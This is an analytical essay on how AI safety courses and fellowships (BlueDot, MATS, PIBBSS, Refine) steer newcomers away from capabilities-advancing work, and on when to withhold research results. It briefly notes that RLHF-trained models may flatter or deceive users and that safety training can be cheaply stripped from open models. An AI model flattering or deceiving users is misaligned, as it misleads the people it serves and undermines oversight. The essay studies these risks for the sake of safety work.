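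The unit on training safer models treats RLHF in the same way. One of the three required readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* is the organisation's own article on seven flaws in the method. For example, models trained with RLHF may flatter or deceive their users, and anyone with a copy of an open model can cheaply remove its safety training. The article credits RLHF with making models helpful and humanlike, but it doesn't mention that this might have sped up AI development, or that people in the field have argued for years about whether it did.

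An older BlueDot Impact course, on AI alignment, gave the subject more attention. The critique of interpretability is required reading in *Unit 6*, and Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF is optional reading in *Unit 3*. The optional readings on interpretability also include the induction heads paper, but not the H3 paper that drew on it. A participant could therefore study the best-documented case of an interpretability finding that influenced model design without learning about that influence.

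Discussions can go beyond the reading list, and an expert leading one on RLHF may well bring up ChatGPT. But then whether a group hears about capabilities externalities depends on who leads it. BlueDot has only 30 hours, and a new course has to explain what alignment is before it can explain how alignment research might go wrong.

### Courses that teach the risk directly

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other, includes a required section called *Back-fire Risks* in its curriculum. The section takes 3 hours and 15 minutes and explains that many of the abilities that help agents cooperate can also make them dangerous. An agent that can make binding commitments can use them to keep promises or to make credible threats. Understanding what others believe helps an agent to coordinate with them, but also to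 deceive them. Communities need punishment to uphold their norms, but extortionists also use it to make their victims pay.

The section then introduces differential technology development through the example of cars and seat belts. The number of road deaths depends partly on which arrives first. The section says that nobody has a clear answer to what this means for cooperative AI, and that people might have struggled to see the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. It advises readers to think about the risks whenever they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish, and to consult safety-minded colleagues about anything that looks risky.

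The longest exercise takes 45 minutes. Participants review the papers they have read in the course, looking for any whose research might have a downside and any that seem to have none. This is good training for newcomers because the papers come from people they have just been learning from, so they can't assume that respected researchers have already dealt with the problem. The exercise would also fit into BlueDot's course, taking up 2.5% of the time.

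The exercise could make all research look dangerous. Almost any paper has a conceivable downside, and someone who only learns to imagine downsides may give up a useful project over a negligible risk. Participants would also need to estimate how large the effect is and whether others would have produced it anyway, which is much harder to teach in 45 minutes than imagining downsides.

Hendrycks's machine learning safety course also includes a lecture on the balance between safety and capabilities. The review *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* praises the course for saying that safety research should make progress while advancing capabilities as little as possible. But it also complains that some topics, such as cyberdefence, have no obvious connection to the central risks. A project can avoid advancing capabilities and still do nothing for safety, so a newcomer also needs a threat model.

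### Choosing a threat model

BlueDot Impact introduces threat models in *Unit 1*, where the required readings explain how a model can exploit a badly specified goal and why alignment could be hard. The more explicit essays, on how AI might defeat humanity or how the world might gradually slip out of human control, are optional. The second half of *Unit 5* is more concrete, with required readings on coups, pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and the gradual loss of human influence. The unit ends with a part called "Break the kill chain", which borrows a military term for the steps an attacker has to complete. Someone who has learned to break a disaster down into steps can ask which steps a project would interrupt.

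The last unit covers what participants should do themselves. They spend 1 hour and 50 minutes choosing a focus and another hour writing a one-page plan. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* mostly encourage people to start work. One explains how software engineers can make a first contribution to AI safety in less than a week. Another, BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, answers "probably yes if you can code".

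This is reasonable advice for somebody who would otherwise spend a year reading. It's riskier for a machine learning engineer, because a project they can finish in a week will probably resemble their earlier work. BlueDot also invites researchers to find the open problems they are best placed to work on. That helps people use their expertise, but the neuroscientist arrived at replay the same way. The one-page plan would be a good place to ask how the project could speed up AI, since participants have not yet started work on the project.

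In 2023, MATS required every scholar to submit a research plan a month into the in-person part of the programme. According to Kidd, the plan had to include the threat model the scholar was addressing, a theory of change (the steps by which the work would reduce the risk), and a schedule with outputs and deadlines.

The programme also taught research skills under three headings. Breadth covered literature reviews, building a toolbox of methods and noticing gaps in existing work. Depth covered forming hypotheses that an experiment could test, learning the skills a project needed, and setting checkpoints. Epistemology covered how to tell whether a project made sense. Scholars learned to identify threat models and to reason backwards from a good outcome to a useful next step. They also practised a method in which a builder proposes a solution and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which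 it fails.

Breadth and depth make people better at any kind of research, including capabilities research. Training in epistemology is the part most likely to change what they work on. For example, a breaker might have asked the neuroscientist, "Who is supposed to be causing the forgetting?"

But she could also have written a plan that met every requirement. Her threat model might have been that a careless customer unknowingly removes a model's refusals, and somebody then uses the model to plan an attack. Her theory of change would have been that replay preserves the refusals. Both are coherent, but the requirements would not have made her consider what else replay does. MATS could fix this by adding the red-teaming question from the X-Risk Sheet.

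### Working with a mentor

MATS fellows still write a plan of this kind in 2026. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, which also gives the terms for autumn 2026, fellows usually choose a research direction with their mentor. By the middle of the programme, they must write a report on their project's threat model, theory of change and deliverables. The autumn programme lasts ten weeks, so the report may not be due until week five. A fellow who finds a serious problem then has to abandon half of their work or carry on and hope the problem doesn't matter. A short version of the report in the first week would be more likely to change the project.

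A good mentor would raise the problem before then. Many mentors work at AI companies, and mentors often know what these companies are looking for. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could have told the neuroscientist that developers very much wanted models that learn continually.

The same experience can give mentors a blind spot. A researcher at a company that sells AI models may think a method is good because it is useful to the company. Even a mentor who has thought carefully may disagree with half the field, as Christiano did about RLHF. A newcomer who simply trusts such a mentor adopts the mentor's position without examining it.

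In 2023 MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentor thought about the problem and then make up their own minds. To encourage disagreement, it invited seminar speakers with opposing views. Scholars generally shared an office with others who had the same mentor, but MATS tried to house them with people from other groups and mixed the groups for discussions. Several scholars changed mentors during the programme because their research interests had diverged.

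Telling newcomers to think for themselves protects them from inheriting a mentor's mistakes, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice. Leahy didn't defer to OpenAI's staff, who knew far more than he did about the dangers of language models. When a mentor says a project will help capabilities more than safety, the newcomer has to decide whether the mentor is right, and being told to think for themselves doesn't make that decision easier.

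Newcomers probably get more individual attention from mentors than they used to. MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the summer of 2022. Its *Winter 2024* page lists 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows per mentor fell from 4.4 to 1.2, although several mentors may now share a group of fellows. MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, and some spend much more. An hour is enough to go over the latest results, but the mentor and fellow may never discuss whether the project is a good idea.

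### Review during the work

A project can change after the plan is approved. A fellow who sets out to make a model more honest may find that the method also makes it better at mathematics, and be tempted to write about that instead. Someone needs to notice the change, and the mentor may miss it because they are excited about the result too.

From the winter of 2022–23, MATS employed Scholar Support staff, who met scholars one to one to help with research strategy and stalled projects. MATS separated this support from evaluation so that scholars could bring up problems they wouldn't have taken to their mentor. This separation matters for capabilities externalities because a scholar who hopes for a recommendation letter has little reason to tell their mentor that the mentor's favourite idea might be harmful, but could safely tell someone with no influence over their career.

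In the Winter 2024 cohort, MATS replaced Scholar Support with Research Management, whose managers held weekly check-ins with fellows and gave mentors structured reports. Regular check-ins make it more likely that someone will notice when a project drifts. The reports help mentors, but a fellow who knows the mentor will receive one may be less willing to voice doubts. Letting fellows mark part of a conversation as confidential could reduce this problem while keeping the benefits of the check-ins and reports.

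Most of what research managers do would help a capabilities project as much as a safety project. In 2026 their work includes restarting stalled projects, giving feedback on plans, and helping with productivity, job applications and conference submissions. A manager who rescues a bad project makes it do more harm. Managers steer people towards better projects only if they are also willing to ask whether a project should continue, and know enough about the field to recognise when it shouldn't.

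MATS has more leverage when fellows apply for an extension, which can fund them for another 6 to 12 months. It decides on the basis of the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work from the main programme. About three quarters of fellows continue, and because extensions last so much longer than the main programme, they account for about 60% of the time that people spend at MATS. A reviewer who doesn't know the fellow can be more candid than a research manager who has met them every week. If MATS asked these reviewers to consider capabilities externalities, it could stop funding the worst projects before most of the money had been spent. By then, though, the fellow may already have published something. (Whether to publish at all is a separate decision, on which mentors sometimes advise restraint.)

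### Advice on what comes next

When a course or fellowship ends, newcomers often take the first opportunity that comes up. Good advice can prevent this, and it doesn't have to be expensive. BlueDot Impact's *Personal Theory of Impact* project is for people who have read a lot and become less certain of where they would be useful. Participants talk to people in the field, try out their ideas and narrow down their options. 80,000 Hours publishes a reading list based on what its advisers most often recommend, and suggests that readers also apply for a one-to-one call.

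Unlike a reading list, an adviser can ask about a newcomer's plan. But in an hour's conversation, the adviser learns only what the newcomer chooses to mention. If the neuroscientist had described her project as a way to protect safety training, an adviser who didn't know much about continual learning would probably have encouraged her.

Advisers and programmes also have their own incentives. BlueDot looks for promising participants during its courses and introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leaders. Its course page lists well-known employers of its alumni, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An organisation that raises money by pointing to such successes has a reason to steer people towards impressive jobs, which may not be the ones where they'd do most for safety.

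### Programmes for people from other fields

The neuroscientist might have got better help from a programme designed for people like her. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, started a fellowship in 2022 for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics. It pairs each fellow with a mentor who works on AI safety, so neither the fellow nor the mentor has to know both subjects.

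Such a mentor can connect the outsider's knowledge to a threat model, and might have pointed the neuroscientist towards her test for hidden dangerous knowledge. But the fellowship is based on the idea that knowledge of brains, ecosystems or markets is relevant to AI, and people have used the same idea to build better AI systems. The more a fellow's explanation of intelligence applies to machines, the more useful it may be to someone who designs them. PIBBSS therefore has at least as much reason as MATS to ask its fellows about capabilities.

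Conjecture, the company Leahy co-founded, took a different approach with Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran in 2022. It supported a small group of people for about three months while they developed their own approaches to alignment. Shimi wanted ideas that differed from established researchers' work, so he had reason not to push participants towards existing agendas. Not pushing them may help if those agendas are all wrong, but it also gives them less of the correction that could stop them from repeating an old mistake. Since participants did mostly conceptual work rather than training models, any effect on capabilities would probably have come from somebody else using one of their insights.

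Both programmes published retrospectives on their first cohorts. Other organisers can learn from these what went well and what the people running the programmes would change, but neither had a comparison group. An evolutionary biologist who works on deceptive AI after a fellowship might have done so anyway, because she was already interested enough in AI safety to apply.

LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion about AI safety, orients newcomers through moderation rather than a programme. After a surge of new users in 2023, its moderators raised their standards for what newcomers could post about AI. They expect new users to study existing arguments first, and they reject first posts that fall well short. This saves experienced researchers from correcting the same misconceptions repeatedly, and shows newcomers that other people have thought about the subject before them.

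The policy could also turn away the people who most need correction. Shlegeris could advise Leahy only because Leahy had announced his plan in public. A newcomer whose post about a poorly thought-out project is rejected may read more and come back with a better one, or may carry on without telling anyone. A short reply explaining what is wrong with the project would do more good than a link to a reading list, but it would take much more of a moderator's time.

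### Does orientation change what people work on?

There appears to be no published before-and-after survey or controlled study that shows whether orientation steers newcomers away from projects with large capabilities externalities. The programmes publish other figures, but these don't measure that effect.

Fellows gave a recent MATS programme an average score of 9.4 out of 10, with a median of 10. These scores show that fellows were glad to have taken part, but they don't measure whether the programme steered anyone away from harmful work. A fellow could give top marks to a programme that helped them finish a harmful project quickly, or rate a mentor poorly for talking them out of it.

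MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. This figure doesn't reflect which projects they chose, so the neuroscientist would have counted as a success. It also doesn't show what the alumni would have done without MATS, since the programme selects people who already want to work on safety.

The scholars who changed mentors are more relevant, because their research did change direction. But they changed because their interests had diverged, and Kidd doesn't mention anyone who changed over concerns about capabilities. Leahy's week in June 2019 is the best-documented case of advice changing a newcomer's mind, but that advice was about whether to release a finished model rather than what to work on.

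Orientation may still work, since people in other professions learn from courses and mentors, and safety researchers probably do too. But a course can teach somebody to explain capabilities externalities without affecting what they choose to do when they get a promising result.

### A study that could measure the effect

BlueDot or MATS could run a randomised trial to test whether orientation changes newcomers' project plans. BlueDot, for example, could ask everyone on its technical course to write a one-page project plan in the first week. It could then randomly assign half of the discussion groups to spend an hour looking for ways their projects could advance capabilities, using the red-teaming question from the X-Risk Sheet. The other half would spend the hour on ordinary project planning, to account for the possibility that an extra hour of thought might improve a project whatever the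 topic. Everyone would write a new plan at the end of the course.

Several judges would then rate each plan without knowing which group its author had been in or when they had written it. Some judges should be safety researchers, and others should be people who build models and can tell what a developer would find useful. They would estimate how much the project could help safety and whether it had a substantial capabilities externality. The organisers would have to remove any passage that discusses externalities, because otherwise the judges could guess who had done the exercise and might reward people for having learned the right words.

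The number of participants needed depends on how well the exercise works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each half of the trial needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ is the share of final plans with a substantial externality after ordinary planning and p₂ is the share after the exercise. BlueDot would need more than this because people who discuss their plans together influence one another. If the plans within a group of eight are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the number rises by 35%. The table assumes that 20% of plans have a substantial externality after ordinary planning. That figure is invented, since nobody has measured it.

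| Share after the exercise | People in each half | People in each half, in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 98 |
| 10% | 196 | 265 |
| 15% | 902 | 1,217 |

If the exercise halved the share of such plans, BlueDot would need about 530 people, or roughly 66 groups. That seems feasible for an organisation that has trained more than 10,000 people in about four years. MATS would find it harder. Even if it randomised fellows individually, it would need around 390, more than three times its largest cohort.

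People may not follow their plans, so the organisers should also look at what they worked on a year later. For anyone who had developed a new method, the organisers could use Hendrycks and Mazeika's two-step measurement. They should also count abandoned projects, because the exercise would have failed if the people who did it had fewer externalities only because they had given up on research.

MATS could get some evidence sooner from documents it already has. Its fellows have been writing down their threat models and theories of change since at least 2023, and many have since published their results. Judges could compare the plans with the papers to identify projects that moved towards capabilities, and the fellows could say whether a mentor or research manager had tried to stop the shift. This would show how common the problem is and at which stage it usually begins, but without a comparison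 group, MATS couldn't tell how much its support had helped.

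## When should a result be held back, and who should decide?

A researcher can check a project carefully, take a mentor's advice and still end up with a result that would help people build more capable AI. Publishing it can't be undone, and keeping it secret has serious drawbacks for newcomers.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, spreads or might spread. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or, in AI, the code for a faster training method. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a competent developer needs to work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because pointing to it saves others the trouble of searching.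 A researcher who publishes a paper but withholds the code can therefore still create idea and attention hazards.

Most capabilities externalities are what Bostrom calls development hazards, a broader category in which progress in a field gives people new abilities that turn out to have bad consequences. His main example is the physics that led to the atomic bomb, but he also includes medical advances that lower infant mortality, since they could contribute to overpopulation. Almost any useful research is an information hazard in this sense, so calling a result a hazard isn't enough to decide whether to publish it. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard didn't exist. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information attract attention to it, and that secrecy encourages corruption.

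### Why the most optimistic person decides

Suppose five researchers separately discover the same training method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Four realise this and keep quiet, but the fifth underestimates the harm and publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should. This is true even if they are all unbiased and want what is best for everyone.

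In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Say that the true value of publishing is −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person will wrongly think that publishing is beneficial if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. If N people decide separately, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

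P = 1 − 0.84ᴺ

For five people, this is 58%. The table compares it with the chance that a majority of the same people would vote to publish.

| People who could publish | Chance of publication if each decides alone (%) | Chance if they vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 7 |
| 5 | 58 | 3 |
| 9 | 79 | 1 |

Voting helps because one person's large error no longer decides the outcome. It also rarely blocks a good result. If the true value were +1, five people would vote to publish it 97% of the time.

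People who can't consult each other can still allow for the curse by setting a higher bar for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar for a case in which actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their values are typically about as far from zero as the estimates are from the true values. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often wrongly take the curse to apply to every kind of decision-maker.

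The model assumes that people make independent errors, but safety researchers often read the same forums and learn from the same mentors. If they all overlook the same danger, a vote won't reveal it. A researcher should therefore ask at least one person outside their own circle.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem. If a result is worth +1 and any of five people can block it, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 58%. A group that wants to avoid both errors needs something closer to a majority vote than to a unanimity rule.

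The main objection to the argument is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues' replies to the objection are that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. The second reply is more convincing for research. Ellsberg had to overcome strong pressure to keep quiet, whereas a scientist with a new training method works in a profession that rewards people for publishing first.

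### MIRI: private unless there is a reason to publish

In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to align than the methods behind current machine learning, and that it couldn't tell whether success would also help capabilities.

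Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for each result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable without making them faster, and its discoverer would have had good reason to share it. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. If MIRI's ideas turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and nobody could predict what other people would build on them in five or ten years.

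Soares also thought that privacy helped people think. He and other researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. These impressions come from people who favoured the policy, but the reasoning is sensible. A group can explore an idea before deciding whether to publish it, without assuming that it is dangerous.

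MIRI expected that holding back results would make it harder to recruit and raise money, reduce feedback from outsiders, and lead to some duplicated work. It could cope with these problems better than most because it already had donors and a long public record.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024 the institute was prioritizing policy and public communication. It doesn't seem to have published most of the private work, so outsiders can't judge whether secrecy prevented any harm, or whether criticism would have shown earlier that the approach wasn't working.

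### Conjecture: secret, private or public

Conjecture, which Leahy co-founded in 2022, published much more detailed rules that year. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* applies only to information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. It gives five examples: code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, a theory that leads to such a technique, the news that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose, and the news that it is interested in using one. The last two are attention hazards, since the technique is already public.

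These rules required staff to classify every project as secret, private or public. Staff could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with certain groups, such as the whole company or another safety organisation. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret would be dismissed.

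The lists are short because every extra person could leak. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Under Conjecture's policy, a private project can be published only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering people such as Christiano and Yudkowsky as the outsiders. Asking outsiders is a good defence against a team that overrates its own work, but requiring unanimity within the team gives each member a veto. Everyone who knows a secret must also agree before it can become private, and one reader pointed out that this gets harder as more people learn the secret. Another reader worried that waiting for outsiders would turn decisions that should take days into months, and suggested that the outsiders promise to answer within a fixed time, such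 as a month.

A third reader asked for a report on how the rules were working after six months, while acknowledging that secrecy might make this difficult. Conjecture also put the policy on its own website but doesn't appear to have published a full account of what happened when staff followed it. Other organisations can copy the rules but have little evidence about whether they work.

### Interpretability: deciding case by case

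Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, reject a general rule and argue that whether to publish depends mainly on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how easily it advances capabilities. They are most concerned about foundational findings, because a better understanding of neural networks often suggests ways to improve them. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one of them recalled that they wrote the post partly because of worries about the H3 architecture, whose designers had drawn on work on induction heads.

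Some readers thought it was too cautious. One of them argued that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing helps safety more in relative terms. On this view, researchers should withhold a result if they can see specifically how it would advance capabilities, but not if the possibility is vague. Physicists had good reason to withhold particular findings that would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but not to stop publishing physics.

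Another reader replied that interpretability seemed safe only because it didn't yet work very well. If researchers understood AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough to rewrite it by hand, they would also know a lot about how to build better systems. This reader expected any deep insight to help alignment and capabilities about equally, and thought people would discover the exceptions only years after publication. If so, when researchers decide whether to publish, they can't yet make the comparison that Hobbhahn and Chan recommend.

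Several readers defended publication for more practical reasons. One quoted the argument that interpretability tools, like other software, improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. Its proponent would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could easily look inside their models. This is a good argument for publishing tools, but a weaker one for publishing an explanation of what an architecture is missing, since a small group can use that for safety without much help from the public.

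The case-by-case approach has mostly prevailed. Anthropic has said that it weighs the safety benefits of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and that it formally reviews difficult cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a shared research agenda by contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, several universities and Apollo Research, the safety organisation that Hobbhahn went on to lead. These groups clearly still think that interpretability research is worth publishing in general, but their publications can't show how many results they withheld or whether they withheld the right ones.

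### A finding from a newcomer's first year

Jay Bailey, a software engineer who moved into AI safety, writes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that his mentor on one project asked him and his colleagues not to publish a finding, for fear that it would improve AI capabilities.

A reader replied that people working on capabilities at OpenAI had probably tried such experiments already. The reader still thought the mentor's request was reasonable, because the finding might help ordinary users of leading models do more damage, and safety researchers probably couldn't do much with it. A result may therefore be worth holding back even if a large company already knows it, since other readers may be more worrying than the company.

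The claim about OpenAI was also a guess. Companies don't announce every experiment, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that they increasingly do safety research themselves. An experienced mentor is more likely than a newcomer to know what the companies' staff have tried, which is one reason to take such a request seriously.

The mentor may have been right, but readers can't check without seeing the finding. Bailey later spent eighteen months at the UK AI Security Institute and then joined the non-profit Arcadia Impact, so withholding a result didn't keep him from a career in the field.

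### What secrecy costs newcomers

Soares could rely on experienced colleagues to criticise his private work, but a newcomer working alone may get no feedback. If they keep a poor idea private, they may spend months on it when a reader could have explained the problem in an afternoon. Conjecture, despite its strict rules, told its staff that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their entire value comes from sharing them.

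Employers and fellowships also need work to judge applicants by. A senior researcher who withholds a paper has older papers to show, but a newcomer may have no others. The mentor can describe the withheld work in a reference, but this only helps if the employer trusts the mentor.

Secrecy also wastes other people's time. If a student finds that a promising method doesn't work and tells nobody, the next student may spend three months discovering the same thing. Failed experiments rarely help capabilities researchers much unless they reveal something about what does work, so newcomers usually have little reason to withhold the results.

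Finally, a newcomer who keeps a result secret may never find out that it was wrong. An impressive improvement might come from a bug or from test questions leaking into the training data. Leahy discovered how weak his copy of GPT-2 was only by testing it against the original. A newcomer may also be slow to question a result because they enjoy having one that is too dangerous to publish. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people in secretive organisations gain status from access to deeper secrets.

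### Whom to ask, and when to publish anyway

Most newcomers' results would help developers very little, so newcomers should normally publish unless somebody can identify a specific danger. Those who are worried should start by asking their mentor, who will know whether their employer or programme has its own rules. They should also ask a safety researcher with no stake in the project and someone who knows what developers already do, such as a member of an AI company's safety team. It's best to choose people who can keep a secret and describe what the result does before explaining how it works.

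Each adviser should answer before hearing what the others think, so that they don't all repeat the first person's mistake. The most useful questions are:

- Is the result real, and is it new?
- Who could use it to make AI more capable, and what could they do that they can't do now?
- How soon would they probably discover it without this paper?
- What would safety researchers do with it, and how much of it do they need?

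If most of the advisers favour publication, the newcomer should usually publish even if one objects. But if the objector describes a severe harm that the others hadn't considered, the advisers should discuss it and vote again. A newcomer should also publish if nobody can name anyone likely to use the result, or if the method is already well known and the paper adds only a safety finding. If an adviser hasn't replied within a month, the newcomer can ask somebody else.

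If the advisers think the result should stay private, they should set a date to reconsider, perhaps six months later, because others may have published something similar by then. A newcomer who still disagrees should normally respect the decision. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that the newcomer can keep arguing for publication but shouldn't publish alone.

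Publishing only part of the work is often best. The invented neuroscientist's advisers might reasonably ask her to withhold her replay method. Safety researchers mainly need to know how far ordinary training weakens a model's refusals, and whether adding some of the original safety examples would prevent this. She could test both and publish the results under her own name without describing replay.

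## Do people trained for safety end up building capabilities?

A newcomer can withhold one worrying result, but they will produce many more over a career. If a programme teaches someone to run large experiments and they spend the next ten years making models more capable, that work will probably matter more than anything they did as a trainee. Some alumni of safety programmes go into capabilities work. The most detailed public figures come from MATS, but they leave a lot uncertain.

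### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It based its statistics on 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, was working on capabilities. Others were doing something else, such as a postdoc on an unrelated subject.

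MATS originally gave the capabilities figure as 7% and listed five alumni who did such work. It then removed two because they hadn't completed the programme before the winter of 2023–24, so the report didn't cover them. Two of the remaining three first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late for the statistics, which left one. Adding those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also replied late.

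The correction is fair, but the late replies are still informative. Survey researchers sometimes treat late repliers as a rough guide to people who never reply, and two of the three alumni in capabilities work replied late. MATS doesn't say how many people replied late in total, so those two could be a fifth of the late repliers (if there were ten) or only a twentieth (if there were forty).

A response rate of 46% means that there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't reply in time. If a share q of those 85 worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni was

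(1 + 85q) ÷ 157

| Non-respondents working on capabilities | All alumni working on capabilities |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 100% | 55% |

The last row is absurd, but the survey can't rule out any of the others. People who have left safety work have less reason to answer a safety programme's survey, so the true figure was probably higher than 1.4%.

### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

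A higher figure appeared in a 2026 discussion on LessWrong. Asya Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving (a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy), argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that more people should go into field-building, which she calls capacity-building. When a reader asked how many people such programmes send into capabilities, one commenter wrote that MATS's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The commenter presumably works at MATS, since they wrote "our alumni", and is probably Kidd, since the comment revises an estimate he published in 2023.

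The comment gives the ratio but no counts, so outsiders can't see how MATS classified each job. The data may come from a check that MATS described in 2024, when a reader asked how many alumni had gone to the big AI companies. MATS answered that the survey was incomplete and that it was separately finding out where each alumnus worked, usually from public information. If that check is the source, 8:1 is a better guide than 1.4%, because the check doesn't depend on who answers a survey.

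MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If the ratio uses the same definition of safety work, about 10% work on capabilities. The Cognitive Revolution put the number of alumni at 446 in January 2026, so roughly 45 would be in capabilities jobs. That averages five or six from each of the eight programmes up to the summer of 2025, which is more than MATS thought likely in 2023, although cohorts were smaller then.

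Among the people who replied in 2024, the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs was 56:1. Non-response could explain the gap between that figure and 8:1. If the 85 people who didn't reply worked on safety as often as those who did, about 14 of them would have had to be in capabilities jobs to bring the whole group to 8:1. Later cohorts may also have gone into capabilities more often, or MATS may classify some jobs differently from the people who do them.

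A newer survey of MATS alumni has no figure for capabilities work. MATS received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, and MATS (2026) analysed 106 of them. Added up across cohorts, the results put 101 people at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. At least 81 people must therefore be in both groups, perhaps because MATS counted a company such as Anthropic as both. The accompanying text gives a range of 50% to somewhat over 80% for safety organisations, which is much lower than 101 out of 106, so one of the two must be wrong. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

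In the survey, alumni most often said the programme had given them better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30). Both would also help them get a job on a capabilities team.

Figures from other programmes often don't show how many participants went on to build capabilities. BlueDot's count of nearly 1,000 people in full-time safety work leaves out anyone who went into capabilities. Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023, and Bergal reports that 60% of them named a programme or organisation it funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. This is some evidence that field-building changes what people do, though Bergal acknowledges that the sample wasn't representative. Coefficient Giving also chose people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the survey can't show how many others from the same programmes went into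 different work.

### Which jobs count as capabilities jobs?

In the 2024 survey, alumni classified their own jobs, and MATS published the descriptions from the three in capabilities work. One was on the "pretraining team at Anthropic" and another did "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was working on startups meant to improve AI safety, at an incubator for defensive technology. MATS doesn't say which of the three was the one person behind the 1.4%, so the only capabilities worker in the statistics may have been the one trying to build safety companies.

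Alumni on safety teams at the big companies generally chose alignment or control, but some also chose capabilities. Two colleagues doing the same work could therefore have answered differently if one considered its purpose and the other its effects. The hypothetical neuroscientist would have chosen alignment even though her method helped models learn new tasks. If Kidd is right that all safety work is capabilities work, everyone who chose alignment or control could also have chosen capabilities.

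Job titles aren't much more reliable. In an argument over whether 80,000 Hours should advertise jobs at OpenAI, one forum commenter proposed that a job is a genuine safety role only if any qualified person who took it would increase safety faster than capabilities, and thought there was almost no chance that OpenAI had such a role. A job can fail this test even when the person doing it makes the world safer, because a less careful person in the same job might not. The test is therefore reasonable for a careers organisation, which doesn't know who will apply, but too strict for assessing what particular alumni have achieved.

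Another commenter on Bergal's post worried that some people whom everyone would classify as safety researchers are in effect working on capabilities. The alignment methods they develop may keep today's models well behaved but fail on much more capable ones, and companies may use those methods to release models sooner. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument, but knew people who did. Reclassifying two of every eight safety researchers as capabilities researchers would change the 8:1 ratio to 6:3, and reclassifying four would change it to 4:5.

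### When does a programme break even?

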